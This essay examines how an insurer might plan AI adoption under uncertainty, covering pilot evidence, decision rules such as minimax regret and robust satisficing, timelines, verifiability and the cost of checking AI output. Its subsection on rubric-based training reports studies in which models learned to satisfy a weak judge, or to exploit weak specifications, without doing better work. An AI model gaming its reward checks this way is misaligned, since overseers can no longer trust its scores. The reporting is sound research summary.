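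The most reassuring figure comes from a survey by Jitterbit (2026), an automation software company, in which only 2.5% of organisations reported a failed project or a negative return. The respondents worked for companies that had already begun using AI, and managers may be reluctant to tell a supplier that a project failed. ITPro's *Why do AI initiatives fail* repeats the widely quoted prediction by Gartner, a technology research firm, that more than 40% of agent projects will be cancelled by the end of 2027, which cannot yet be checked against results.

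Success rates for particular kinds of work are more useful to the insurer than any of these averages. A survey by the consultancy Bain in the third quarter of 2025 found that 40% of pilots in software development went on to large-scale use. In customer service, sales, marketing and general office productivity, the share was between a fifth and a third. The survey had only 197 respondents, but it separates programming from work more like the insurer's. A director who expects most claims pilots to reach large-scale use needs a reason to think the insurer is unusual.

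Reaching production is also a poor measure of a pilot's value. On Tewari's account, a pilot is worthwhile when it improves the later decision, so a cheap one that leads the insurer to drop a bad project may have been a success. A system can also reach production and deliver little. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of 501 American business leaders, 15% said their companies had fully deployed systems of several agents working together, according to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). Many of those companies used them for work with little risk and little return.

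The same survey suggests where firms could learn the most from pilots. Among the leaders, 72% named scattered or inaccessible data as a barrier to wider use, 70% named difficulty trusting and controlling agents, and 67% named the cost and complexity of connecting them to existing systems. Only 5% called their business processes highly prepared. A better model would solve few of these problems, and a firm that waits will still have most of them when it starts.

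A pilot can also miss these problems if the firm makes it too easy. The Mondaq article describes pilots that run on hand-picked data with enthusiastic volunteers and no security review, and then fail under ordinary conditions. As a counterexample, it cites a company that deployed an AI voice agent at five of its more than 2,300 franchise locations in under eight weeks. The consultancy helped run that project, and it covered few locations, so the example is better evidence that a firm can complete a security review quickly than that the agent will work everywhere.

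The insurer should therefore try the system on a random sample of recent claims, including those with missing papers and bad handwriting, and include some handlers who did not volunteer. It should complete the security review during the pilot and set a date for deciding whether to deploy or stop. It should spend more on work that will outlast the current model, such as compiling a set of old claims with answers that senior handlers have agreed on, than on instructions tuned to that model. The insurer could then test next year's model on the same claims, even if this year's fails.

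## Choosing a plan that holds up in every scenario

The insurer can run a pilot to find out whether a system handles small motor claims. The directors must still choose a plan for the whole department while they disagree about which of the four scenarios will happen. They can estimate how well each plan would do in each scenario, but they then need a rule for weighing the results.

### Three plans in four scenarios

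The table gives invented payoffs for the insurer's three plans, in millions of dollars over five years. A payoff of zero means the insurer earns the same amount as it would by keeping its present methods if AI changed little.

| Plan | Neither | Office automation only | Superintelligence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit fully | −40 | 60 | −20 | 30 |
| Wait | 0 | −30 | 0 | −40 |
| Proceed in stages | 10 | 35 | 5 | 15 |

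Committing costs the insurer $40 million if neither event happens, because it has paid for a system that cannot judge difficult claims and has dismissed many of the people who could. The insurer gains $60 million if office automation arrives alone, but only $30 million if superintelligence arrives too, because the models keep changing and it has to keep rebuilding its system. Waiting costs the insurer nothing until rivals automate and take its customers.

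The staged plan beats waiting in every scenario, so a director who accepts these figures can reject waiting without any forecast. But the staged plan's figures are optimistic. They show a profit even if AI disappoints, although many pilots lead nowhere and running two ways of working at once is expensive. If the staged plan lost money in the first scenario, waiting would be the best plan there.

### Weighing the scenarios by probability

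The usual rule is to choose the plan with the highest expected value, which is the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. With the directors' illustrative probabilities of 50%, 20%, 15% and 15%, the staged plan is worth

0.50 × 10 + 0.20 × 35 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.15 × 15 = 15,

or $15 million. The table repeats the calculation for directors with other views.

| Director's view | Probabilities, in the order above | Commit | Wait | Stages |
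|---|---|---|---|---|
| The illustrative figures | 50/20/15/15 | −6.5 | −12 | 15 |
| Superintelligence usually brings office automation | 59/11/6/24 | −11 | −12.9 | 13.7 |
| Firms adopt AI slowly | 66/4/24/6 | −27 | −3.6 | 10.1 |
| Office automation is very likely | 10/50/10/30 | 33 | −27 | 23.5 |

The first three directors disagree about AI but should all vote for the staged plan. The fourth, who puts the chance of office automation at 80%, should vote to commit. The third director's vote is the least secure, because that director should prefer to wait if the staged plan lost more than about $11 million in the "neither" scenario instead of gaining $10 million.

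The philosopher John Broome thinks that policymakers facing climate change should still settle on their best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected value. According to Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2022), researchers who study deep uncertainty worry that the best plan under one guess can be terrible under other probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. If the fourth director persuades the board to commit and the third director's probabilities are closer to the truth, the insurer should expect to lose $27 million when it could have expected to gain $10 million.

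### Keeping regret small

The directors could avoid probabilities by looking at regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best plan in a given scenario. If office automation arrives alone, the best plan earns $60 million and the staged plan earns $35 million, so its regret is $25 million.

| Plan | Neither | Office automation only | Superintelligence only | Both | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
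| Commit fully | 50 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Wait | 10 | 90 | 5 | 70 | 90 |
| Proceed in stages | 0 | 25 | 0 | 15 | 25 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the directors choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is again the staged plan. They can do this even if they disagree completely about how likely each scenario is. But they also have to ignore anything they do know about those likelihoods, because a regret of $25 million counts the same whether its scenario has a 50% chance or a 1% chance.

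### Setting a floor

A third approach is to decide what outcome would be good enough, then choose the plan that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) call this robust satisficing.

The staged plan is the only one that never loses money. It is also the only acceptable plan if the directors can tolerate a loss of up to $30 million, because committing and waiting can each lose $40 million.

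A higher floor can change the answer. No plan earns at least $20 million in every scenario, but committing earns that much in two scenarios and the staged plan in only one. A board that sets a high target will therefore tend to gamble. The directors should set the floor before they see the payoffs and base it on something outside the table, such as how much the insurer can lose before it breaches its regulator's capital requirements.

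### Robust Decision Making

Real plans have far more than four possible outcomes. Around 2000, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making, a method for testing plans against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate it with a 2000 study in which David Robalino and Lempert compared ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

1. **Set out the problem.** The analysts list the goals, the available plans and the main uncertainties, and build a model that connects them. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology and a combination of the two, in a model of many separate energy users choosing what to buy.
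2. **Generate futures.** The analysts give each uncertain quantity a plausible range, unless the evidence supports a single figure. Robalino and Lempert used a search program to find 1,611 combinations of values that represented the possibilities well.
3. **Test every plan in every future.** The analysts record how each plan performs, often as regret, and look for the conditions in which it fails. Robalino and Lempert narrowed their uncertainties to the five that mattered most to the decision.
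4. **Show the trade-offs.** The analysts work out how likely the bad conditions would have to be before another plan became better. The combined policy was the better choice if serious climate damage and departures from textbook market behaviour both had at least a moderate chance.
5. **Look for counterexamples and repeat.** The analysts search the futures they left out for cases that would overturn the result. They may then revise the plans or add new ones. Thorstad gives the example of planners who discover a new design for a flood wall while studying how the first designs fail.

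The insurer can do the fourth step by hand if it considers only the first two scenarios. Let p be the chance of office automation. Committing is worth −40 + 100p and the staged plan is worth 10 + 25p, so committing is better only if p is above two-thirds. Adding the two superintelligence scenarios, with the same relative weights as in the directors' illustration, raises that threshold only slightly, to an overall chance of office automation of about 68%.

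The fifth step may be the most valuable. The staged plan's largest regret comes from expanding too slowly when office automation arrives alone. Suppose the insurer spends an extra $3 million preparing for the next stage by negotiating prices and testing the system on more kinds of claims. The payoffs might become 7, 45, 2 and 22. The largest regret would fall from $25 million to $15 million, and on the illustrative probabilities the expected value would rise from $15 million to $16.1 million. The directors would have improved the plan without settling their disagreement about AI. Lempert and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to identify trade-offs, and say that it does not determine the best strategy.

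A department of 400 people can test its plan with a spreadsheet that varies when agents become reliable, how much it costs to check their work, and how fast competitors move. This would probably show most of the weaknesses that a model with 1,611 futures would, so the department hardly needs the larger model.

### When a rejected plan changes the choice

Suppose a supplier offers a fourth plan, a larger and riskier version of full commitment that would pay −60, 110, −40 and 30. The best result under office automation alone rises from $60 million to $110 million, which changes the regrets of the original plans even though their payoffs stay the same.

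| Plan | Largest regret with three plans | Largest regret with four |
|---|---|---|
| Commit fully | 50 | 50 |
| Wait | 90 | 140 |
| Proceed in stages | 25 | 75 |
| The supplier's plan | – | 70 |

Under minimax regret, the directors should now commit fully instead of following the staged plan. The supplier's offer has changed their choice between those two plans, even though they should turn the offer down.

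Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which a candidate who cannot win changes who wins. They recommend a fixed floor instead, because adding a plan does not affect whether the others meet it. They also argue that regret is a poor guide to catastrophes. If every available plan would bankrupt the insurer, the least bad plan has zero regret even though it too leads to bankruptcy.

Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want to avoid plans that will look foolish in hindsight. Directors who turned down a chance to earn $110 million will indeed have more to justify. Mogensen and Thorstad think this matters much less than avoiding the problem of the losing candidate.

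Some dependence on the available options may be reasonable, though. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that it is essential to robust choice, using a version of Pascal's wager. A man would gain so much from following the right god that he should choose a religious life if he gives that god more than a 5% chance of existing. With one religion on offer and very little evidence, 5% might seem reasonable. With more than 20 rival religions and equal evidence for each, he cannot give every god a 5% chance, so he has no good reason to pick any one of them, which shows a weakness in his original reasoning.

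An insurer choosing among 25 similar start-ups, each claiming that it will dominate the market, would be in the same position. The supplier's plan, by contrast, reveals no weakness in the reasons for preferring the staged plan. Nehring shows that a new option can sensibly change a choice, but not that the supplier's plan should change this one. The directors can still use regret to find where a plan gives up the most money, as they did when they improved the staged plan, and then make the final choice using the floor and the expected values.

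### Who chooses the scenarios

The choice of scenarios can also change the result. If the board drops "neither" as too pessimistic, committing and the staged plan tie, each with a largest regret of $25 million. If the board instead adds a price war in which committing earns $100 million and the staged plan earns $20 million, the staged plan's largest regret rises to $80 million and the rule favours committing. This happens even if every director thinks the chance of a price war is one in a thousand.

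Lempert recommends that experts, decision-makers and the public work out solutions together, using several models instead of one. This makes it harder for one person to rig the list of scenarios, and would let both the sceptic and the enthusiast on the board include the future that worries them. But a longer list is more likely to contain an extreme case that determines the largest regret. When the directors compare plans by regret, they should say which scenario produces the figure and whether anyone considers it likely.

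### Whether satisficing avoids probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad's main worry about robust satisficing is that it may bring in probabilities "via the back door". A director who says that one plan succeeds in more scenarios than another has to decide how much weight each scenario gets, and weighting them equally is much like calling them equally likely.

The same problem arises if the directors compare sets of probabilities. Suppose they want an expected value of at least $10 million. The staged plan meets this target under all four sets in the earlier table, while committing meets it under only one. To treat that count as evidence, a director might give each set a 25% chance of being correct. But the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that doing so in effect averages the sets. Here the average is about 46%, 21%, 14% and 19%, which is a single forecast of the kind the directors said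 they could not make.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply, that none of the four sets may be correct and the right response to poor evidence may be an imprecise opinion that includes them all. In that case, counting the sets does not mean assigning each a chance of being true. They are unsure whether this will persuade people, and they admit that it helps less with scenarios, because exactly one scenario will happen.

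The objection matters little when one plan meets the floor in every scenario, as the staged plan does with a floor of zero, because the directors don't need to count anything. It matters when each plan fails in different scenarios. The directors then have to judge which failures are more likely, and they should do so openly.

Mogensen and Thorstad's comparison with voting also gives the directors a reason to look for a plan that is good enough instead of the plan that is best on the most forecasts. Suppose six of ten directors favour the staged plan and four favour committing. The staged plan is then divided into two versions, one starting with motor claims and one with home claims, and the six split evenly between them. Committing then wins with four votes, against three for each staged version. If each director could approve every acceptable plan, both staged versions would probably keep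 six votes. The "voters" in their argument are sets of probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.

They leave the question open because other voting methods might work better. They also note that robust satisficing has almost no track record, because analysts developed these methods recently for policies whose effects may take decades to appear. The insurer will know by 2031 how its plan turned out, but one result will be weak evidence of whether it used a good rule.

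### Whether under-preparing costs more

Some people think planners should prepare for the earliest plausible date for transformative AI because being caught unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues set out this argument for governments. If it arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, developers might deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards and regulators might have to improvise. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared will have paid early for technical staff and testing facilities that are useful anyway.

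The insurer's payoffs support the argument as long as its only options are to commit or wait. In the first two scenarios, committing is better once the chance of office automation passes about 31% (40/130), because the insurer would lose far more by wrongly waiting than by wrongly committing. A director who thinks automation probably won't happen could therefore still vote to commit.

Sarma and colleagues reply that the harms of preparing too much are easy to overlook. Money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present problems. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, block defensive uses of AI and discourage research. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. The argument can also justify almost any expense. A 0.1% chance of losing $10 billion is worth $10 million to avoid, but no one can show that the true chance is not 0.01%,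 in which case avoiding the loss would be worth only $1 million.

Looking for actions that are useful on both early and late timelines resolves the dispute. In the insurer's case, the staged plan removes most of the asymmetry. With that plan available, the chance of office automation needed to justify committing rises from 31% to two-thirds, because committing must now beat the staged plan, not only the worst alternative.

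However, Sarma and colleagues accept the asymmetry for security. They recommend that governments assume the shorter of the plausible timelines when preparing for dangerous capabilities, because starting a testing programme too early does much less harm than being caught unprepared. This distinction seems right, because a developer's mistakes can harm outsiders far more than an insurer's can.

### Investments that need a timeline

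The investments that Sarma and colleagues consider worthwhile on any timeline include technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and track their progress, forums for international coordination and, for AI laboratories, safety research. These investments remain useful because they do not depend on a particular type of AI. Sarma and colleagues also advise governments to support research, computing infrastructure and training continuously, because stopping and restarting programmes whenever forecasts change is expensive.

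Other policies make sense only if AI arrives early, such as strict near-term safety requirements, or only if it arrives late, such as a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to state their timeline assumptions and revisit them as evidence comes in.

The insurer can do the same with its own steps. A ten-year contract for today's system makes sense only if AI improves slowly or the supplier passes on the improvements. The board could approve the test set of old claims now, and require a forecast with a stated date and probability before approving a long contract or a large cut in staff.

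"Good on any timeline" is a slight exaggeration. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. If the insurer needs two years to put its records in order and rivals deploy capable agents in one, the work will not help it during the first year. The insurer therefore has a reason to start with the parts that become useful soonest.

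### Hedging towards short timelines

In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord recommends hedging against transformative AI arriving soon, when the world would be least prepared. He would give short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone warrants. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little, but he suspects that people already working on AI risk may have gone past hedging and begun to bet on an early date.

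Such a bet would lead them to neglect slow projects. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives sooner at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. He guesses that if someone's best project, ignoring AI timelines, would take 5 to 10 years to pay off, it is still their best about half the time once they account for those timelines. Long timelines also call for different plans, because the leading companies, governments and technologies may all have changed by the time transformative AI arrives.

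Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether early scenarios deserve extra weight. The note separates a scenario's probability from its leverage, meaning the amount of good someone can do if it happens. People who favour short timelines argue that these scenarios offer high leverage because few others would be working on the problem and because AI systems would be more likely to seize control from humanity.

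Longer timelines also have advantages, because people would understand the problem better and could build up more money and staff. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which supports much work on AI risk, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would be about two to six times as large by the end of the period.

Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is likely to go well. Two Forethought researchers separately estimated how much more valuable this future would be if AI research became fully automated in 2035 instead of 2027. One estimated 29% and the other 54%, so work aimed at 2027 would have to reduce the risk of takeover by that much more than work aimed at 2035 to do as much good. They think people with the right expertise who can start immediately may achieve this. Funders may do better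 to aim nearer 2035, because new projects need time before they can use large sums well. For work on improving the future in other ways, they tentatively favour aiming at timelines of more than 10 years.

These estimates are very fragile. One researcher's figure for the value of the future after 2027 was almost five times the other's, and they say the ranking could have been reversed if they had made the estimates on a different day. The distinction between probability and leverage is much more useful than the numbers.

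Under the illustrative probabilities, the staged plan is worth $27 million more to the insurer than waiting. About $21 million of that comes from the two scenarios with office automation, although their combined probability is only 35%. The insurer therefore has good reason to give those scenarios more than 35% of its attention. But the payoffs already include the heavy cost of being unprepared, so a director who raised the 35% probability to be safe would be counting that cost twice.

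## Why work that is easy to check is automated first

Under the staged plan, the insurer hands some work to AI now and leaves the rest for later, so the directors need to predict which work AI will learn to do well first. In 2025 the AI researchers Andrej Karpathy and Jason Wei separately argued that it will be the work whose results are easiest to check, because developers can train models on such work by trial and error.

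### How a model learns from a checker

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the checker is a program that compares the answer with a known one or runs tests, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's judgment that this method became the major new stage of training in 2025.

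Suppose a developer gives a model the same repair invoice 16 times, and the model reads the total correctly four times. A correct reading scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the average is 0.25. One common training method compares each attempt's score with that average. The four correct attempts score 0.75 above it, so training makes the steps that led to them more likely. The 12 wrong attempts score 0.25 below it, so training makes their steps slightly less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to read an invoice, so its skill isn't limited to human skill.

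The model learns nothing from an invoice that it always reads correctly or always misreads, because every attempt then scores the same as the average. The developer therefore needs many tasks that the model can do some of the time. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a study of training models to write code that meets a formal specification, reports that training also depended on tasks near the limit of the model's ability.

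### Karpathy's conditions and Wei's law

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compares AI with earlier computing in *Verifiability*, a November 2025 post. In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether a programmer could write down its exact steps, as with bookkeeping. He thinks the best predictor today is whether a model can practise the job, which requires a way to start a new attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and score each one automatically. He expects rapid progress in mathematics, code and puzzles with correct answers, and slower progress in creative work, strategy and tasks that need context and common sense.

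Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the solution's real quality.
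- It is easy to rank solutions from better to worse.

Reading an invoice has nearly all of these properties. Estimating how long a neck injury will need treatment lacks at least two, because experienced handlers may disagree and the answer isn't known for years.

Wei supports his law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as he also says, benchmarks without the first four properties struggle to become popular, so few well-known tests could show how AI does on work that is hard to check. Nobody has measured the relationship precisely enough to call it "proportional", as the law does.

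His observation that people can make a task easier to check is more useful to the insurer. Reading code to find mistakes is tedious, but once someone has written good tests, anyone can run them on any solution. The insurer's test set of old claims would likewise make claims handling easier to check. This is harder to do for other tasks. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and it takes years to find out whether a new diet improves people's health.

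### Three meanings of "verifiable"

Karpathy and Wei write mainly about checks that a program can run during training. A manager who calls work "verifiable" may instead mean that staff can spot mistakes in the output, or that the results will eventually reveal them. The same work can be easy to check in one of these ways and hard to check in another.

| Work | Can a program check it during training? | Can the user check it at work? | What do later results add? |
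|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Yes | Yes, with a calculator | Almost nothing |
| Code | Largely, if the tests cover what matters | Partly, since the user can run it but may miss bad design | Security flaws and maintenance problems, sometimes months later |
| Claims decisions | Partly, against closed claims | Easily for an invoice total, poorly for an injury | How the injury healed, or what a court decided |
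| Legal advice | Only in parts, such as whether a cited case exists | A lawyer can, but most clients can't | A ruling, if the matter ever reaches court |
| Strategy | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | One result, years later, that luck may explain |

Estimates in injury claims can be easy to check in one sense and hard in another. A handler who receives an estimate of two years' treatment has no quick way to check it. But the insurer may have thousands of closed files that record how long treatment lasted, and a program can score a model's estimates against them. A model could therefore become very good at estimating treatment times even though nobody can check its estimates when it makes them. Kim draws a related distinction in *rethinking verifiability* between a problem that comes with its own test and one where the trainer has answers to similar past problems.

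Closed files have gaps, though. If the insurer refused a claim and the customer gave up, the file doesn't show whether the refusal was right. A developer who treated past decisions as correct would train the model to repeat the handlers' mistakes. A model also can't learn about a treatment that doctors introduced in 2025 from files that date from 2020.

### How well the idea has predicted progress

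The sharpest contrast so far is between models' performance in mathematics and code and their everyday judgment. Karpathy (2026) said in an April 2026 talk, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, that from December 2025 coding agents produced large pieces of work that he rarely had to correct. Yet when a user asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, leading models might recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. Similarly, a model solved an open mathematics problem in 2026, but Naam's data show slow progress in real research tasks. Software pilots also had a higher success rate in Bain's survey.

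Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to answer open-ended medical questions. It scored about 39 out of 100 on HealthBench-Hard, a test that grades answers against doctors' criteria. Small models can get about 80% on a standard mathematics test after a few hours of training. But the medical score counts criteria met, while the mathematics score counts correct answers, and the designers of each test chose how hard to make it. The gap is therefore weak evidence about whether medicine is harder for AI than mathematics.

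A fairer test would rate jobs in advance and then see which ones AI takes over. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) provides the ratings. A language model scored 17,951 tasks from 894 US occupations on eight properties, including how the result could be verified, how easily a computer could simulate the setting, and how soon feedback arrives. Tasks that need a human body score zero. Each occupation's rating is the average of its task scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

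Insurance claims and policy processing clerks score 70, the ninth-highest of all occupations. US statistics put the adjusters who investigate and decide claims in a separate occupation, so this score is less alarming for the insurer's senior handlers than it looks. Chief executives score low because their work is hard to simulate on a computer and people disagree about what counts as success in it.

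The scores also peak among mid-level staff. This seems to conflict with Amodei's warning about entry-level office jobs, but the entry-level average includes many physical jobs, such as cleaning, that score at or near zero.

Among tasks that need no physical work, the ratings barely correlated (−0.10) with earlier human judgments about where language models save time. Editors and writers, for example, can save a lot of time with AI even though their output is hard to check. If the index is right, AI could help the insurer a great deal with some work long before the insurer can leave that work to AI.

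The index may be wrong. Two other language models gave very similar scores, but they could share the first model's mistakes, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet compared the index with actual automation. Until someone does, the index is a detailed statement of the theory and not independent evidence for it.

AI has also taken surprisingly long to master some tasks that are easy to check. Models miscounted the letters in "strawberry", for example, although a one-line program can check the answer. Karpathy's explanation is that models improve at a task only if it is verifiable and "labs care". He thinks GPT-4 played chess better than its predecessor largely because OpenAI had added a lot of chess data. An insurer whose claims handling is easy to check could therefore still wait years for a capable model if no developer thinks the work is worth the effort, unless the insurer trains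 one itself.

### Training without an exact checker

The main objection to the theory is that developers no longer need an exact checker. They can write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and have another model judge whether each attempt meets it.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on medicine and science. For each question, a strong model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelled by importance. In one version of the method, an essential criterion counts 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Suppose that, for a letter refusing a claim, giving the right reason is essential, citing the policy clause is important, and including a phone number is optional. A letter with the reason and the phone number but no clause scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. Training can use that score just as it would use one from an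 exact check.

The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, the broader medical test, than training in which the judge simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. In another experiment, rubrics written with the reference answers led to a score of 35.9%, against 32.0% for rubrics written without them, so someone still had to know what a good answer looked like.

Developers have since reduced the training data the method needs and combined it with exact checks. Zhu and colleagues' system used 5,166 training examples and slightly outscored a rival that used 28,000. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work in which using exact checks for some questions and rubrics for others did better than using either alone. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent for operating computers that learned from program checks in games.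 For open-ended tasks, a version of the same model judged success from the record of the agent's actions and the last five screenshots.

A model trained against a judge can learn to satisfy it without doing better work. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak judge and then had three stronger judges review the results. Early in training, the stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met. By the end, they rejected 65%. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

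The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues used both to train their models and to grade the main comparison. Some of their 31% gain may therefore come from training the models to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

Even the better judge did not solve the problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who did not see it preferred the model from before training. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. A refusal letter could likewise meet every criterion on the insurer's list and still describe the accident wrongly, if the list did not include accuracy.

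Exact checks have a milder form of this weakness. In *Automating Formal Verification*, models earned rewards by exploiting specifications that required too little. The proof checker worked correctly, but it could check only those requirements. After the researchers removed the easy and faulty tasks, the success rate on new problems was only 9.7%.

### Whether skills carry over

AI might also learn to do work that nobody can check by practising work that a program can check. Yin, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) by training copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised competition mathematics, scored by an exact checker, and another practised open-ended conversation, scored by a model trained on human preferences.

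| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, exact checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation, preference model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The copy trained on conversation improved at mathematics almost as much as the copy trained on mathematics, though it did slightly worse on the hardest competition problems. This is some evidence against a strict version of Wei's law, because the model got better at checkable work without an exact checker. Training on mathematics also improved conversation, but the transfer was weaker. It produced about 45% of the gain from conversation training on AlpacaEval (25.6 of 56.9 points) and about 71% on Arena-Hard (37.7 of 52.9).

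These conversation tests measure which answer another AI model prefers, which is very different from measuring whether a model can settle an injury claim correctly. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) is more discouraging about work that depends on specialist knowledge. Training on code improved results in both code and mathematics, but training on either one did not improve knowledge-intensive reasoning. Neither study settles how well the largest models, which developers train on far more varied tasks, apply what they learn from one kind of work to another.

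The evidence supports a weaker claim than Wei's. Exact checks make training faster and harder to cheat, and rubrics and transfer extend some of the benefit to other work. Karpathy himself said in 2026 that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent. That is probably true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a supporter can explain any success by saying the task was verifiable. The directors should therefore rate how verifiable their own work is before they see how AI performs on it.

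### An order without dates

Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones. Very little office work has all five. For other tasks, the theory predicts the order of automation but not the time between one task and the next. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink similarly say that their index shows where this kind of training can work, while wages and investment determine when firms use it. Someone must also pay to build each training environment, which makes sense only for work that people do in large volumes.

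A forecaster who expects superintelligence soon can accept that easily checked work is automated first, because AI research is fairly easy to score, and automated researchers might then find better ways to train models on other work. A sceptic can accept this too and expect progress to slow once AI has learned the easily checked work. An insurer that must wait two years to learn whether each injury estimate was right can complete only two full rounds of learning from new cases in a five-year plan, while a coding model can complete thousands in a day.

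*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) formalises the sceptic's view. In its model, doing a task produces data that helps to automate that task and sometimes others. Automation can follow many paths at first, but if it becomes complete, the last stretch is always slow, because the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. In a simple case, a share that halves between year 10 and year 20 doesn't halve again until year 40. The result depends on the model's assumptions about data, and it wouldn't apply to a system that could learn a new job from a few examples.

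The theory also gives the directors a reason to review their four scenarios. By 2031, AI could be far better than people at mathematics and programming but still estimate injuries badly. That would not meet the directors' definition of superintelligence, and the insurer might also see little office automation. The outcome would then fall under "neither", despite the advances in mathematics and programming.

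A director who expects superintelligence in 2028 and one who expects it in 2050 can agree to automate invoices first, small motor claims next and injury claims last. They will still disagree about how many years the insurer should keep training new injury handlers.

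## How the cost of checking decides what to deploy

The directors can agree on which work to automate first, but they must also decide when a system is good enough to use. That depends on how cheaply and reliably the insurer can check the system's output, because a good check can make even a system that makes many mistakes worth using.

### What a claim costs when AI handles it

Suppose an AI system settles a small motor claim and a handler checks the result. The insurer always pays to run the system and to check its work. If the system makes a mistake and the check catches it, a handler redoes the claim. If the check misses it, the insurer suffers a loss. The average cost of the claim is therefore

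a + c + (1 − p)[dR + (1 − d)L]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Cost of running the system | $1 |
| c | Cost of checking the result | $8 |
| p | Chance that the system gets the claim right | Varies |
| d | Chance that the check catches a mistake | Varies |
| R | Cost of redoing the claim | $40 |
| L | Loss from a mistake that the check misses | $2,000 |

These figures are invented. A handler who settles the claim without AI costs $40, so AI is cheaper when

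p > 1 − (40 − a − c)/[dR + (1 − d)L]

If the check catches 95% of mistakes, the average mistake costs $138 (0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 2,000). The insurer has $31 a claim left after paying for the system and the check, so it can afford a mistake on 22% of claims (31/138). AI saves money if it gets more than about 78% of claims right. If the check catches only half of the mistakes, the average mistake costs $1,020 and AI must get about 97% right. Without a check, the insurer saves the $8 a claim that checking costs, but every mistake costs $2,000, so AI must get about 98% right.

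| Claims the system gets right | Check catches 95% | Check catches 50% | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $37 | $213 | $401 |
| 90% | $23 | $111 | $201 |
| 95% | $16 | $60 | $101 |
| 99% | $10 | $19 | $21 |

At 90% success, replacing the weak check with the strong one saves the insurer $88 a claim. Keeping the weak check and buying a system that makes half as many mistakes saves only $51, and AI would still cost more than a handler.

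The formula leaves out false alarms, in which the check rejects correct work and a handler redoes it needlessly. If the strong check rejected one correct claim in five, its threshold would rise from 78% to 82%. The example also assumes that handlers never make mistakes. If they made a $2,000 mistake on 1% of claims, each claim they settled would cost $60 on average, and the three thresholds would fall to about 68%, 95% and 97%.

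### When a check can replace a forecast

Suppose today's system gets 85% of small motor claims right. With the strong check, each claim costs about $30, so the system saves money now, whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2050. With the weak check, the insurer would have to wait until the system got 97% right, and the directors would still disagree about when that will happen.

How long they might wait depends on the forecast. If a system makes errors at a constant rate per step, raising its success rate from 78% to 97% means cutting that error rate to about an eighth. That equals three doublings of METR's time horizon, which would take a year at four months per doubling and 21 months at seven. But METR's tasks are mostly in software, and a sceptical director could reasonably expect progress in claims handling to take much longer. With the strong check, the directors can start without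 settling how long it will take.

The calculation covers only the cost per claim. The insurer must also earn back the cost of installation, so it still matters how long the savings last and how easily it can swap in a better model.

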